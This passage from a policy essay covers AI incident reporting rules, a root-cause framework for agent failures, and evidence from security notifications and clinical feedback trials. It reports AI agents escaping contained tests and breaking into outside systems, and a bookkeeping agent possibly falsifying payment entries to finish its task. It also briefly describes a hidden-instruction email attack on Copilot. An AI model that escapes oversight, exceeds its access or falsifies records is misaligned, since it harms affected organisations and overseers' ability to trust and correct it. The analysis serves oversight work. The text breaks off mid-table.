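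Both studies graded recommendations by type, and neither measured what each recommendation achieved. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2018) warn in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* against applying a ranking from industry to hospitals without regard to context. The same warning applies to AI, especially to how training is graded. Retraining nurses is a weak remedy because people forget, leave and get interrupted. Retraining a model may deserve a higher grade because it changes every copy at once, although developers can't yet predict well how far the change will generalize. Adding a line to an agent's instructions is more like sending staff a memo.

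### The AI rules as of late 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. The first, in *Article 73* of the European Commission's consolidated text, covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the product regulator) in the country where it happened. The first report may be incomplete, but the provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified.

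Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and might affect a later search for the cause. This is sensible, because a rushed patch can destroy evidence of what went wrong. The European Commission (2025) states in draft guidance on the article that one purpose of the reports is to let the authorities take timely corrective measures.

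None of this applies yet, because amendments postponed the high-risk duties in July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says incident reporting will now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which concerns AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

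The second duty is in force and covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 55, which the law firm act legal quotes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must do so "without undue delay". Companies that voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, then updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the root cause and the corrective actions, so the code comes closer than the other AI rules here to requiring a remediation-ready report.

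In the United States, most incident-reporting rules for AI come from state laws, as Fischer and Presta (2026) explain in *AI Goes Off Script*. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers a few grave events, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The statute requires the report form to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but not the cause or the fix. Members of the public may also use the form, so outside researchers at least have somewhere to send their findings.

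New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027, with a shorter deadline and essentially the same definition. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) describe a new state agency, DIGIT, that will monitor incidents and enforce the New York law. They object that no standards exist for incident reports or for the analysis that should follow them.

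| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Cause and fix | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027) | Serious incident with a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority, in some cases the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure | Provider must investigate and take corrective action | Authority takes measures within 7 days |
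| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incident with a most-powerful general-purpose model | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Corrective measures; root cause under the code | Updates and a final report; AI Office can order measures |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable public authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Neither on the form | No fix plan required |
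| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially as in California | DIGIT | 72 hours | No standard for the analysis | DIGIT monitors and enforces |

The bookkeeping incident would trigger none of these duties, because nobody was hurt and reconciling invoices is not a high-risk use under the act. Most findings about agents wouldn't trigger them either, so these rules are useful to ordinary overseers mainly as models for their own forms.

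### How the rules worked in their first test

The reporting duties did not fit even the serious incidents of 2026 well. Fischer and Presta think no breakout has clearly met the definition in the state laws. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not reach the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the incident showed a need for stronger information-sharing requirements.

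OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. They disagree first about whether the harm made the break-in a "serious incident", a term that under the act covers death and injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta doubt that the break-in qualifies. Commission guidance does include cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

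The other dispute concerns an exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption probably puts the incident outside the reporting rules. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) describes how hard it is to decide how the rules apply when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The exemption looks odd from a safety point of view, since several of the worst incidents happened during tests, but it is easier to defend from the drafters' point of view because a contained test was supposed to affect nobody.

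Companies have to interpret these terms for themselves before deciding whether to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry that its agents had targeted in May. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. Press accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported the takeover of the German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission's confirmation that it had received one, while Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Outside researchers discovered both incidents, so a duty to report that starts when the developer notices an incident would not have brought either to light.

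Where no rule names the recipient, companies choose one and can choose badly. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI found that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Anthropic's late notice to the Philadelphia police was a similar case.

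The AI Office's follow-up has been more promising than the reporting. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, get access to models, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, seek a model's restriction or withdrawal, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It prefers to begin with technical discussions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models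 are used.

This is already more than a coroner can do about an unsatisfactory reply. But it is only a demand for information, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether it will change how either company trains or tests its models.

### Finding out which cause it was

Investigators who are legally required to state an incident's root cause may not know how to find it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, adapts methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the last mistake to the conditions that allowed it.

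The framework has three kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers built the agent and stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and feedback, the learning method, the standing instructions and the harness. Contextual factors, such as a vague task, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with hostile text, are specific to the job. Cognitive errors are the agent's mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term describes visible behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

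Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two kinds, so a single incident usually has several causes that different people can remove. The bookkeeping agent's 17 false entries have at least five possible explanations.

| Possible cause | Kind | What would help to test it | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent took "paid" to mean "dealt with" | Cognitive (understanding) | Its reasoning after the error at step 84; the tool's documentation | Engineer who maintains the tool |
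| It knew the payments were missing and falsified the entries to finish | Cognitive (decision-making) | The same reasoning; its final message | Model developer's training team |
| The tool offered no status for unresolved invoices | Contextual | The list of statuses; the error message; the agent's permissions | The same engineer |
| The standing instructions put closing the month above accuracy | System | The instructions and their change history | Product team |
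| Training rewarded closed months without checking the records | System | Training documentation; the graders | Model developer's training team |

In the framework, a user's request helps to identify only contextual factors, and the developer's documentation only system factors. The agent's reasoning, its actions and the basic log data (times and identifiers) help to identify all three kinds of factor. The reasoning just after step 84 is therefore probably the most valuable record in the bookkeeping case, because it could distinguish the first explanation from the second. It isn't conclusive, because a model's written reasoning does not always match what drives its behaviour.

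An investigator can partly get around this by running the task again. For example, the engineer could add a "needs review" status and replay the run ten times from step 84. If the agent uses the new status every time, the missing option was probably an important cause. If it still marks invoices as paid, the training team has a stronger reason to examine the training rewards. A fair replay needs the same model version, settings and tool state as the original run, so the paper recommends that incident reports include the exact versions and any non-sensitive runtime settings.

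The paper recommends that an incident report contain the versions, a redacted log, and a description of the tools and what they allow the agent to do. The developer and the deploying company should keep the complete logs and show them to investigators who need more. If the report included the complete logs, the personal data in them would either spread too widely or prevent the report from being written.

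Developers may delete their logs before anyone investigates, however. In 2025, when the paper appeared, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt for no storage. If the wholesaler's auditor found the false entries in July, the developer's logs from 2 April might well be gone, and the wholesaler would have only its own copy of the trajectory, if it had kept one. The paper suggests keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making financial decisions.

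Its one worked case is a flaw that security researchers found in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot leak confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The public notices did not reveal whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden instructions or had recognised them and obeyed, so outsiders could not judge whether the fix dealt with the cause.

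Investigators can use the framework to generate hypotheses, but the paper does not measure whether those who use it agree with each other or choose better fixes. The framework's main practical value may be in discouraging investigators from stopping at the first plausible cause. For example, an overseer who writes only "the model made a bad decision" has filled in just one row and sent the finding to just one team.

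### Fix plans, and the case against more reporting

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations, most of them in response to something that went wrong in 2026. It recommends that mandatory reports cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It calls for independent investigations of the most serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it, and rules on what data developers must preserve. It also proposes trials of safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.

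The last recommendation matters most for getting failures fixed. Developers would have to plan fixes, someone would check that they made them, and other companies would learn the lessons. Planned fixes, which METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded, would then be part of someone's job. The Next Web reported that the Commission's spokesperson has already asked for something similar, saying of incident reports that "you have to be quite precise and accurate about the measures" a company intends to take.

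In aviation, the accident investigator proposes the change and the recipient responds, whereas under GovAI's proposal the developer would write its own plan. That is reasonable, because outsiders rarely know enough about how a company trains its models to prescribe a change. But hospital teams also write their own plans, and nearly half of the recommendations in Victoria were weak. A regulator could adopt the hospitals' remedy and refuse any plan that consists only of new instructions, staff training and reminders.

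The obvious objection to wider reporting is the burden. Smyth and colleagues' tests suggest that agents make an enormous number of small mistakes, and a regulator who received a form for each would soon stop reading them. European lawmakers have been moving towards fewer obligations, and the July amendments were meant to simplify the act. But a narrow threshold can leave incidents unreported, as California's silence about Hugging Face shows, so the rules should probably treat near misses differently from serious harm. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from citizens. Matias and Zhang would fund infrastructure that makes each report cheaper to file.

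Confidentiality is harder to deal with because logs can contain customers' data, trade secrets and working instructions for an attack. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* adds that regulators with full access may lack the expertise to analyse what they see, while the experts have no access. Sharing between companies is still at an early stage. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute found in *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that the details of the arrangement were unclear. The forum's brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), endorses the aim of getting actionable information to the right people in time.

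Liability may also discourage candor, because a frank account of a cause helps anyone who wants to sue, and lawyers may advise a company to write as little as possible. According to act legal, the Commission has tried to reassure developers that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That is weaker than a safe harbour, because it does not stop others from using the facts in the report. Fischer and Presta point out that US anti-hacking law requires intent, so it fits poorly with agents acting on their own, though this does not rule out civil claims.

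Aviation offers a precedent for a limited safe harbour. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collects their confidential reports of near misses and removes the names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports promptly, but not for accidents or crimes. An AI version would need similar exceptions, or a negligent company could escape the consequences by reporting first. It might also work less well, because so few companies train frontier models that a description of the incident would often identify the one responsible, even with its name removed.

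Even a strict follow-up rule can fail if it requires the wrong information. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include preventing repeat harms among the uses of incident reports, but a count of replies can't show whether that happened. For the bookkeeping agent, a useful follow-up record might show that the vendor replied after 40 days, that it changed the tool in June, that the agent entered no false payments in ten replays and on two unfamiliar ledgers, and that three more month-end closes passed without a recurrence. A regulator could complete the first two entries from the vendor's letters, but only the last two are evidence that the change worked.

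## Field evidence from software: who is told, and when

Security researchers can often check whether a fix worked without relying on the recipient's word. They scan the internet for machines with a known weakness, write to the people responsible, and scan again to see which machines still have it. They can also randomly assign who gets a message and what it contains, with a control group that gets none. Their experiments are therefore unusually good evidence of what happens after a finding is sent out.

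### What a notice achieves

For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues notified network operators of three kinds of problem: industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach, firewalls that protected a machine's older internet address but left its newer one (IPv6) open, and servers that attackers could use to flood someone else with traffic. Scans had found about 310,000 machines with these problems. The researchers looked up a contact address for each network, then randomly assigned the contacts to different messages, different intermediaries or, for two of the problems, no message. They counted a contact as having acted if it fixed at least one machine.

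A detailed email straight to the operator worked best. After two weeks, the fix rate among operators who got one was three times the control rate for industrial systems and 2.4 times for firewalls. But even in the most successful group, only 18% acted, about 11 percentage points more than without a notice. No message made a significant difference to the servers used for flooding. The firewall result is slightly weaker evidence than the others because the researchers felt obliged to warn every affected operator before another paper revealed the problem, so they used the 25 days before the notices as the control.

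Most of the operators who acted fixed only some of their machines. *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (Li, 2019), which covers the same experiment, suggests that some contacts lacked the ability or permission to fix the rest.

Also in 2016, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, tested notices on 44,790 websites. Nearly all had a known flaw in WordPress, a popular program for building sites, that an update would remove. The other 925 were popular sites with flaws specific to them, which their owners probably did not know about and for which no ready-made patch existed. The researchers split the sites into five equal groups, notified four through different channels and left the fifth alone. Each notice linked to a technical report, so the researchers could see who opened the report.

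Recipients opened 2,064 of the 35,832 reports, or 5.8%. About 40% of the opened reports led to a fix. The 5.8% is roughly the chance of reaching someone, and the 40% combines all the later links in the chain from finding to fix. Multiplying them gives 0.058 × 0.40 ≈ 0.023, so about 2.3% of the reports should have ended in a fix by someone who had read them.

Yet by the end of the experiment 25.5% of the notified sites no longer had the flaw. Most of these sites would have lost it anyway, since 22.9% of sites in the control group also lost it within the month, largely because their owners routinely update WordPress. The gap between the two groups is 2.7 points, close to the 2.3% from the chain. The figures needn't match exactly, because some people who read the report would have updated without a notice, and some recipients may have acted on the email without opening the report. One administrator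 who was told about a single site also fixed several others.

The 2.3% estimates the effect of the notices, while the 25.5% counts every fix, whatever the reason. An organisation that sent such notices without a control group could easily overstate their effect about ninefold.

The notices helped much more with site-specific flaws than with WordPress flaws. Owners fixed 12.6% of the site-specific flaws after a notice and 2.2% without one, compared with 25.8% and 23.3% of the WordPress flaws. Recipients opened 22% of the reports about popular sites but only 5% of the WordPress reports, probably because popular sites have staff who read incoming mail. Site-specific flaws also had no routine update to remove them, so a notice was often the owner's only reason to act. The numbers are small, though, and nine of the 93 fixed sites shared one faulty script from an outside supplier, which a single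 repair fixed. By chance, none of the sites with that script was in the control group.

Fix rates vary widely from one campaign to another. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) lists ten campaigns from 2014 to 2024, including the two from 2016. After emails about Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that made headlines in 2014, operators fixed 57% of the machines. In a 2024 campaign about badly configured servers for internet-connected devices, the figure was 2.25%. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues studied why earlier effects had been so small in *Didn't You Hear Me?* and saw fix rates of 17% and 24% for two kinds of website flaw. These are all raw rates, with no control group's fix rate subtracted, so they can't show which campaign persuaded the most people.

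### Who got the message

Many countries have a computer emergency response team, an official body that passes security warnings on to the organisations affected. Sending this team one list is much easier than finding thousands of addresses, but it worked much less well in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Two days after the firewall notices, 9.8% of operators who had received a detailed email had acted, compared with 3.1% when the notice went through their national team. When the researchers asked the US team to inform its counterparts abroad, the result was no better than sending nothing. One counterpart later said it had never heard from the US team.

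Stock and colleagues compared four routes to the same kinds of site. They got a different ranking.

| Who received the notice | WordPress: reports opened | WordPress: sites fixed | Site-specific flaws: reports opened | Site-specific flaws: sites fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard addresses at the site, such as "webmaster" | 3.1% | 25.1% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Registered owner of the domain name | 6.3% | 26.5% | 16.2% | 11.4% |
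| Company hosting the site | 5.4% | 25.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Response teams and security communities | 6.9% | 25.9% | 37.8% | 16.8% |
| Nobody (control) | – | 23.3% | – | 2.2% |

Intermediaries did well here, but one of them, a closed community of security professionals called Ops-T, accounted for about half of the opened reports on site-specific flaws in its group. Ten of the twenty national response teams replied to the researchers but opened no reports, and probably did not forward them either. Being known and trusted by the people at the next step seems to matter more for an intermediary than having an official role.

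Registered owners opened a fair number of the reports on site-specific flaws, but fewer than 20% of the opened reports led to a fix, compared with 30 to 40% for the other routes. The researchers suspect that owners of large sites are organizationally distant from the engineers and did not pass the reports on. With only 30 opened reports, this is no more than a plausible guess.

A reporter could also write to a customer of the faulty machine's operator, hoping the customer will complain. Cetin, Gañán and colleagues (2017), in *Make Notifications Great Again*, tried this with nameservers, the machines that translate a domain name into an internet address. Some accepted changes from anyone, so an attacker could redirect a company's email. Domain owners usually have to rely on the nameserver's operator to correct the setting, but they have more to lose than the operator does, and the operator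 may listen to a paying customer more than to a university.

That reasoning didn't work out in practice. About 16% of the operators the researchers contacted directly had corrected the setting after 19 days, compared with about 11% when the notice went to their customers and about 5% in the control groups. The 16% and 11% leave out everyone the researchers failed to reach. Nearly 70% of the first emails to operators bounced, as did about 40% of those to domain owners. The operators with a working address may have been more careful than average.

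If the calculation includes everyone the researchers tried to contact, and counts only fixes by those they reached, the rates become 6.5% for operators and 8.3% for customers. The direct route is therefore better for a reporter who already has a working address, but less clearly so for one starting from a public directory.

### Why hosting companies pass the report on

Hosting companies did worst with the site-specific flaws, even though they are easy to find and have technical control over the machines that websites run on. In the WordPress part of the experiment, the five largest were responsible for 2,082 sites and opened none of the reports.

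Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Curtain*, interviewed one person at each of 24 hosting companies and web agencies to find out what happens to security notices. Most interviewees knew about these notices, and many handled them routinely. They cared less about who had sent a notice than about whether it contained evidence, such as logs or a working demonstration. They acted promptly on active abuse, for example by removing a page that impersonated a bank. But they thought the customer should fix flaws that someone might exploit later, since the customer looked after the website's code and the company looked after the server. One interviewee called this "the infrastructure-customer divide". The company would forward notices about such flaws to the customer and usually do nothing more.

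They had practical reasons for this. Hosting fees are too low to cover hours of repair work. One interviewee spoke of a "bajillion" tickets a day. An engineer who changes an unfamiliar site may break it, and the company could then be liable, so some companies ask customers to sign a waiver first. One web agency withheld updates to its own software from existing customers, partly because each site had been customised and partly to encourage them to buy a new version.

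The customers who receive the forwarded notice often have little technical knowledge, according to the companies, and many don't want to pay for help. Each party therefore has a reason to think someone else should act. The Codex developer who replied that a problem belonged "at the model level" divided responsibility in a similar way, as did the models that attributed most of a finance agent's failures to the agent's model.

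A clearer notice would not change the hosting companies' position, because they already understand the notices, but a contract that pays them to repair websites might. The interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, since the companies volunteered and the researchers did not check their answers against company records. The interviews also covered only flaws in websites, and a company might well respond differently to a flaw in its own servers.

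### Detail, demonstrations and reminders

People often cite Li and colleagues as a reason to prefer detailed messages, but their evidence for this is modest. Two days after the notices went out, the detailed message had produced about 56% more fixes than the short ones. The gap then narrowed, and the difference was not statistically significant. The detailed message explained how the researchers had found the problem, why it mattered and how to fix it, so we can't tell from the experiment which part helped. Medical trials have tested suggested actions separately.

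More detailed messages did save some follow-up questions. Of the 23 contacts who wrote back for more information, 15 had received the short message without a link. But longer emails can be harder to deliver. At the end of their experiment, Stock and colleagues sent full details to the control sites that were still vulnerable. The WordPress sites did worse than those that had received only a link to a report, possibly because the new email contained several links and set off more spam filters.

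Translation did not help either. Operators in Germany and the Netherlands fixed fewer firewalls after a message in their own language than after one in English. Several recipients said they had not expected an American university to write in their language and had suspected a scam. Each group had about 30 to 70 contacts, so the difference could partly be chance.

In a study by Cetin and colleagues, linking to a live demonstration of a vulnerability made no significant difference to the fix rate. They built a website where recipients could insert a harmless record into their own nameserver, proving that a stranger could do the same, and included a link to it in half of the notices. Only 12% of the operators who received the link visited the site. The researchers had thought the instructions were simple, but nearly half of the operators' attempts to run the test failed, often because they had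 typed the name of the server instead of the name of a domain.

Among the operators who did visit, almost 60% fixed the problem, compared with around 10% of those who did not. People who follow such a link are probably more willing to act in the first place, so this gap does not show that the demonstration worked. The randomised comparison supports that explanation. Similarly, 40% of opened reports in the website experiment led to a fix, but the rate would probably have been lower if every recipient had opened the report, because the less interested ones would have acted less often.

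The evidence is fairly consistent that a reminder is worth sending when the first message may not have arrived, but does little for people who have read the message and decided not to act. After a month, Li and colleagues sent a second notice to a random half of the contacts who had received a detailed message and done nothing. It had no visible effect for any of the three problems. In the website experiment, more recipients opened reports after each reminder, and a few said that the first email had never arrived.

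Some of those people had good reasons. Twelve recipients of firewall notices replied that the finding was wrong, and six of them said they had left the machines open on purpose. In a small survey attached to the notices, 46% of respondents said they had already known about the problem. They lacked time, a solution or a reason to care.

### When ignoring the finding has a cost

People whose servers are used to flood others with traffic have little reason to fix them, because they rarely suffer from the attacks themselves. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,688 home customers of an internet provider who had devices that attackers could use this way. The provider gave some of these customers a reason to act by putting them in quarantine. Except for a few permitted sites, any site they tried to visit was replaced by a page with an explanation of the problem and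 instructions for fixing it. Other customers received the same information only by email, and the rest received nothing.

Of the quarantined customers, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 75% of those who got only an email and 53% of those who got no notice. Quarantined customers could normally restore their own connection by submitting a short form, whether or not they had fixed anything. Two-thirds did so, and 86% of these had fixed the device anyway. So the provider did not need to keep customers offline until they fixed the problem. Perhaps it was enough that the notice was impossible to miss and that customers had to deal with it before returning to what they had been doing.

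This was a natural experiment. The provider sent notices on only one day a week and could quarantine only 100 customers at a time, so chance largely decided which group each customer ended up in. The high fix rate among customers who received no notice is somewhat inflated. Nearly 30% of them appeared in only one scan, perhaps because a visitor had brought a device for the weekend, and the study counted these devices as fixed when they disappeared. This makes the gap between notice and no notice look smaller than it was. The 12-point gap between quarantine and email is more reliable, because far fewer customers in those two groups had such short-lived problems.

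The provider's emails also did far better than the researchers' emails in the other experiments. The provider wrote to addresses that its own customers had supplied, and the customers knew who it was. Li found a similar advantage in data on 760,935 website break-ins. Owners recovered 43% of sites when the only notice was a warning in search results, and more than 75% when they were contacted directly. Owners who can be contacted directly are probably more attentive than the rest, so the contact itself explains only part of the difference. Recovery also did not always remove the cause. More than 12% of sites were attacked again within 30 days, which Li attributes to owners who cleaned up the site but left the original weakness in place.

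Paper letters may work for a related reason. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos's review includes a 2021 campaign about website privacy settings, in which owners fixed 76% of sites after a letter and 34% after an email. The campaign's researchers had to look up the addresses by hand, so the method takes a lot of work.

Quarantine also has drawbacks. About 11% of the notified customers complained about the disruption, and 16% did not want to change how they used the device. Only someone who controls a device's connection can quarantine it, so a university that finds a weak server abroad does not have that power, and should not have it.

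### The same analysis, overnight and during review

In the experiments described so far, the reporter was a stranger to the recipients. At Facebook, the reporter and the recipients worked for the same company and nobody had to guess an address, but the first attempt still failed.

Infer looks for bugs by analysing code without running it. At first, it ran every night on all of Facebook's Android code and produced a list of issues. The Infer team went through the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. The developers acted on almost none. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms, so inaccuracy explains little of the developers' inaction.

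The team then moved the same analysis to code review, where colleagues check a proposed change before it joins the shared code. When a developer submitted a change, Infer analysed it, usually within about 20 minutes, and posted its comments alongside the human reviewers' comments. The fix rate rose to over 70%.

The result surprised the Infer team but not Facebook's other developers, who offered two explanations. One was context switching. A developer who receives a bug report in the middle of another task has to put that task aside, recall how the faulty code works, and later work out where they left off. During review, the developer is already thinking about the code. The other was relevance. It is hard to tell from a nightly list who should fix an old bug, and the person who wrote it may have moved to another team or left the company, whereas a comment on a new change goes to the person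 who has just written it.

Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't separate their effects, because moving to code review changed both things at once, along with others. During review, Infer normally reported only problems that the new change had introduced, whereas the nightly list included old bugs that evidently hadn't stopped the app from working. A fix also takes less work before the code is in use, and a developer may not want to ignore a comment that colleagues can see. The team did not assign issues to the two methods at random, and the nightly figure comes from very few issues. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a jump from nearly zero to 70%, but how much of it was due to timing is unknown.

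A company could easily test the effects of timing and relevance separately. To test timing, it could send comments to the developer who made the change, with a random subset delayed by two days. The recipient would be equally relevant in both cases, so any difference in fix rate would come mostly from the timing. To test relevance, it could show developers an old bug in a file they are already editing and compare the fix rate with that for bugs they have just introduced.

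Results from Zoncolan, a second Facebook tool, which looks for security and privacy flaws, suggest that lists outside the workflow can be useful to the right recipient. Some findings go to the security engineer on call, who decides whether to comment on a change in progress. Security engineers can also search the full list of alarms and create a task for a product team if an issue is important enough. More than 80% of Zoncolan's reports led to some action. Reviewing such alarms is part of a security engineer's job, so it doesn't interrupt their work, and product teams are probably more likely to act on a colleague's request than on an automated one.

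### From software faults to AI misbehaviour

Some of the obstacles in these experiments should be smaller for AI. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so an outside researcher is unlikely to have half of the reports bounce. But many more firms use AI agents, and a small wholesaler with a bookkeeping agent is probably as hard to reach as the owner of a small website.

The dispute over responsibility seems likely to carry over to AI agents almost unchanged. A website has a hosting company, perhaps an agency, and an owner. An AI agent has a model developer, a product team and a deploying firm, and each can blame another with some justification. The problem may be worse for agents because the cause is harder to identify. Everyone involved with an old WordPress site agrees on which file is out of date, but when an agent falsifies 17 invoices, the tool's permissions, the instructions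 and the training may all have contributed, and no scan can settle which mattered most.

Scans also make it easy to agree that a problem exists, although some operators still disputed that one did. But an agent that misbehaves in three runs out of ten may behave well when the recipient tries it once. A report on an agent therefore needs more evidence than a security notice to be as convincing, and the recipient needs more runs to confirm a fix.

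A WordPress owner can install an update in minutes, but a team whose model overstates its success has no comparable fix. The site-specific flaws are a closer match, since the site owners had no ready-made patch. Among websites, notices had their largest measured effect on these flaws, which is encouraging. But those reports included a link that triggered the flaw and a list of the files involved, so a developer knew where to start. The report to the engineer who maintains the bookkeeping tool can be just as specific, because it can name the field that accepts "paid" without a bank reference. The report to the training team can't point to a line of code. I expect the evidence from software to be a reasonable guide to fixes in tools and permissions, but a rather optimistic one for changes to training.

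The lesson about timing is also easier to apply to tools. An automated reviewer could raise the missing check when the engineer next edits the accounting integration. For training, the nearest equivalent would be to present findings while the team is designing the graders for its next run. But a model's bad habits often appear only after training, when the people who chose the rewards have moved on to other work. (If a model reads the bug report and makes the repair, context switching may matter less.)

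An overseer inside a company could also borrow the idea of quarantine. It might suspend the bookkeeping agent's right to mark invoices as paid until the engineer responds to the finding, much as OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity unless they can quickly show that an alert is false. The agent could carry on with its other work. This would be a bad idea if many findings were wrong, because the clerk would have to enter the payments by hand each time and would soon ask someone to switch the overseer off.

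## Clinical trials of feedback with and without suggested actions

Medical researchers have come closer than security researchers to separating the effect of reporting a problem from the effect of advice on how to fix it. In a few of their trials, every doctor or hospital receives the same findings, and a randomly chosen half also receives help deciding what to do about them.

The findings come from audit and feedback, in which someone measures what clinicians do, such as how often they prescribe a recommended drug, against a professional standard and sends them the result. The result usually summarises care for many patients over several months, so it resembles the bookkeeping report to the training team more than the one to the engineer.

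### What feedback achieves on average

*Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 292 randomised studies for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Most of those who received feedback were doctors, and the studies most often tried to change what they prescribed or which tests they ordered. For 177 studies, the reviewers could compare clinicians who got feedback with clinicians who did not. The median improvement in recommended practice was 2.7 percentage points. The mean was 6.2 points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2), after the reviewers gave larger studies more weight and allowed for studies that reported several outcomes.

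The mean is probably higher partly because a few large improvements pull it up. The middle half of the results ran from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so about a quarter of the measures showed no improvement or got worse. Effects were larger where clinicians started from a lower level and where feedback came with other help, such as training.

The reviewers also used meta-regression, which relates the size of the effect in each trial to the trial's characteristics. Larger effects went with:

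- data about the individual recipient instead of the whole team
- a comparison with top performers or a benchmark
- a local champion whom the recipient already knew
- interactive feedback, with someone to help recipients use it
- an action plan with specific advice

Neither the number of measures in the report nor writing the plan with the recipients made a clear difference. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which the reviewers had not expected.

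Comparisons across trials are weak evidence, so this list is not a reliable recipe for reports on AI agents. Each trial assigned feedback at random, but the choice to include an action plan was not random, and the researchers who included one may also have had more money, more motivated hospitals or an easier problem. The reviewers adjusted for the starting level and the number of other interventions, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Such findings can also be unstable. The result for repetition differs from the 2012 version of the same review, which linked repeated feedback to larger effects.

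### A direct test in intensive care

Roos-Blom, Gude and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of audit and feedback with action implementation toolbox*, randomised which of 21 Dutch intensive care units received suggested actions with their feedback. Every unit got an online dashboard showing how well it managed its patients' pain, an introductory visit, a phone call every four to six weeks, and an empty action plan with room for obstacles, actions, names and deadlines. For ten of the units, the plan came with a list of likely obstacles and suggested actions, some with ready-made materials. All ten got the same list and could adapt or hide any suggestion. The other 11 had to come up with their own ideas.

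A patient's pain management during an eight-hour shift counted as adequate if staff measured the pain and found it acceptable, or if they found it too high, measured again within an hour and found that it had come down. Over six months, the share of adequate shifts rose by 14.8 percentage points in the units that received suggestions and by 4.8 percentage points in the others.

| Measure | Feedback only, before and after | With suggestions, before and after |
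|---|---|---|
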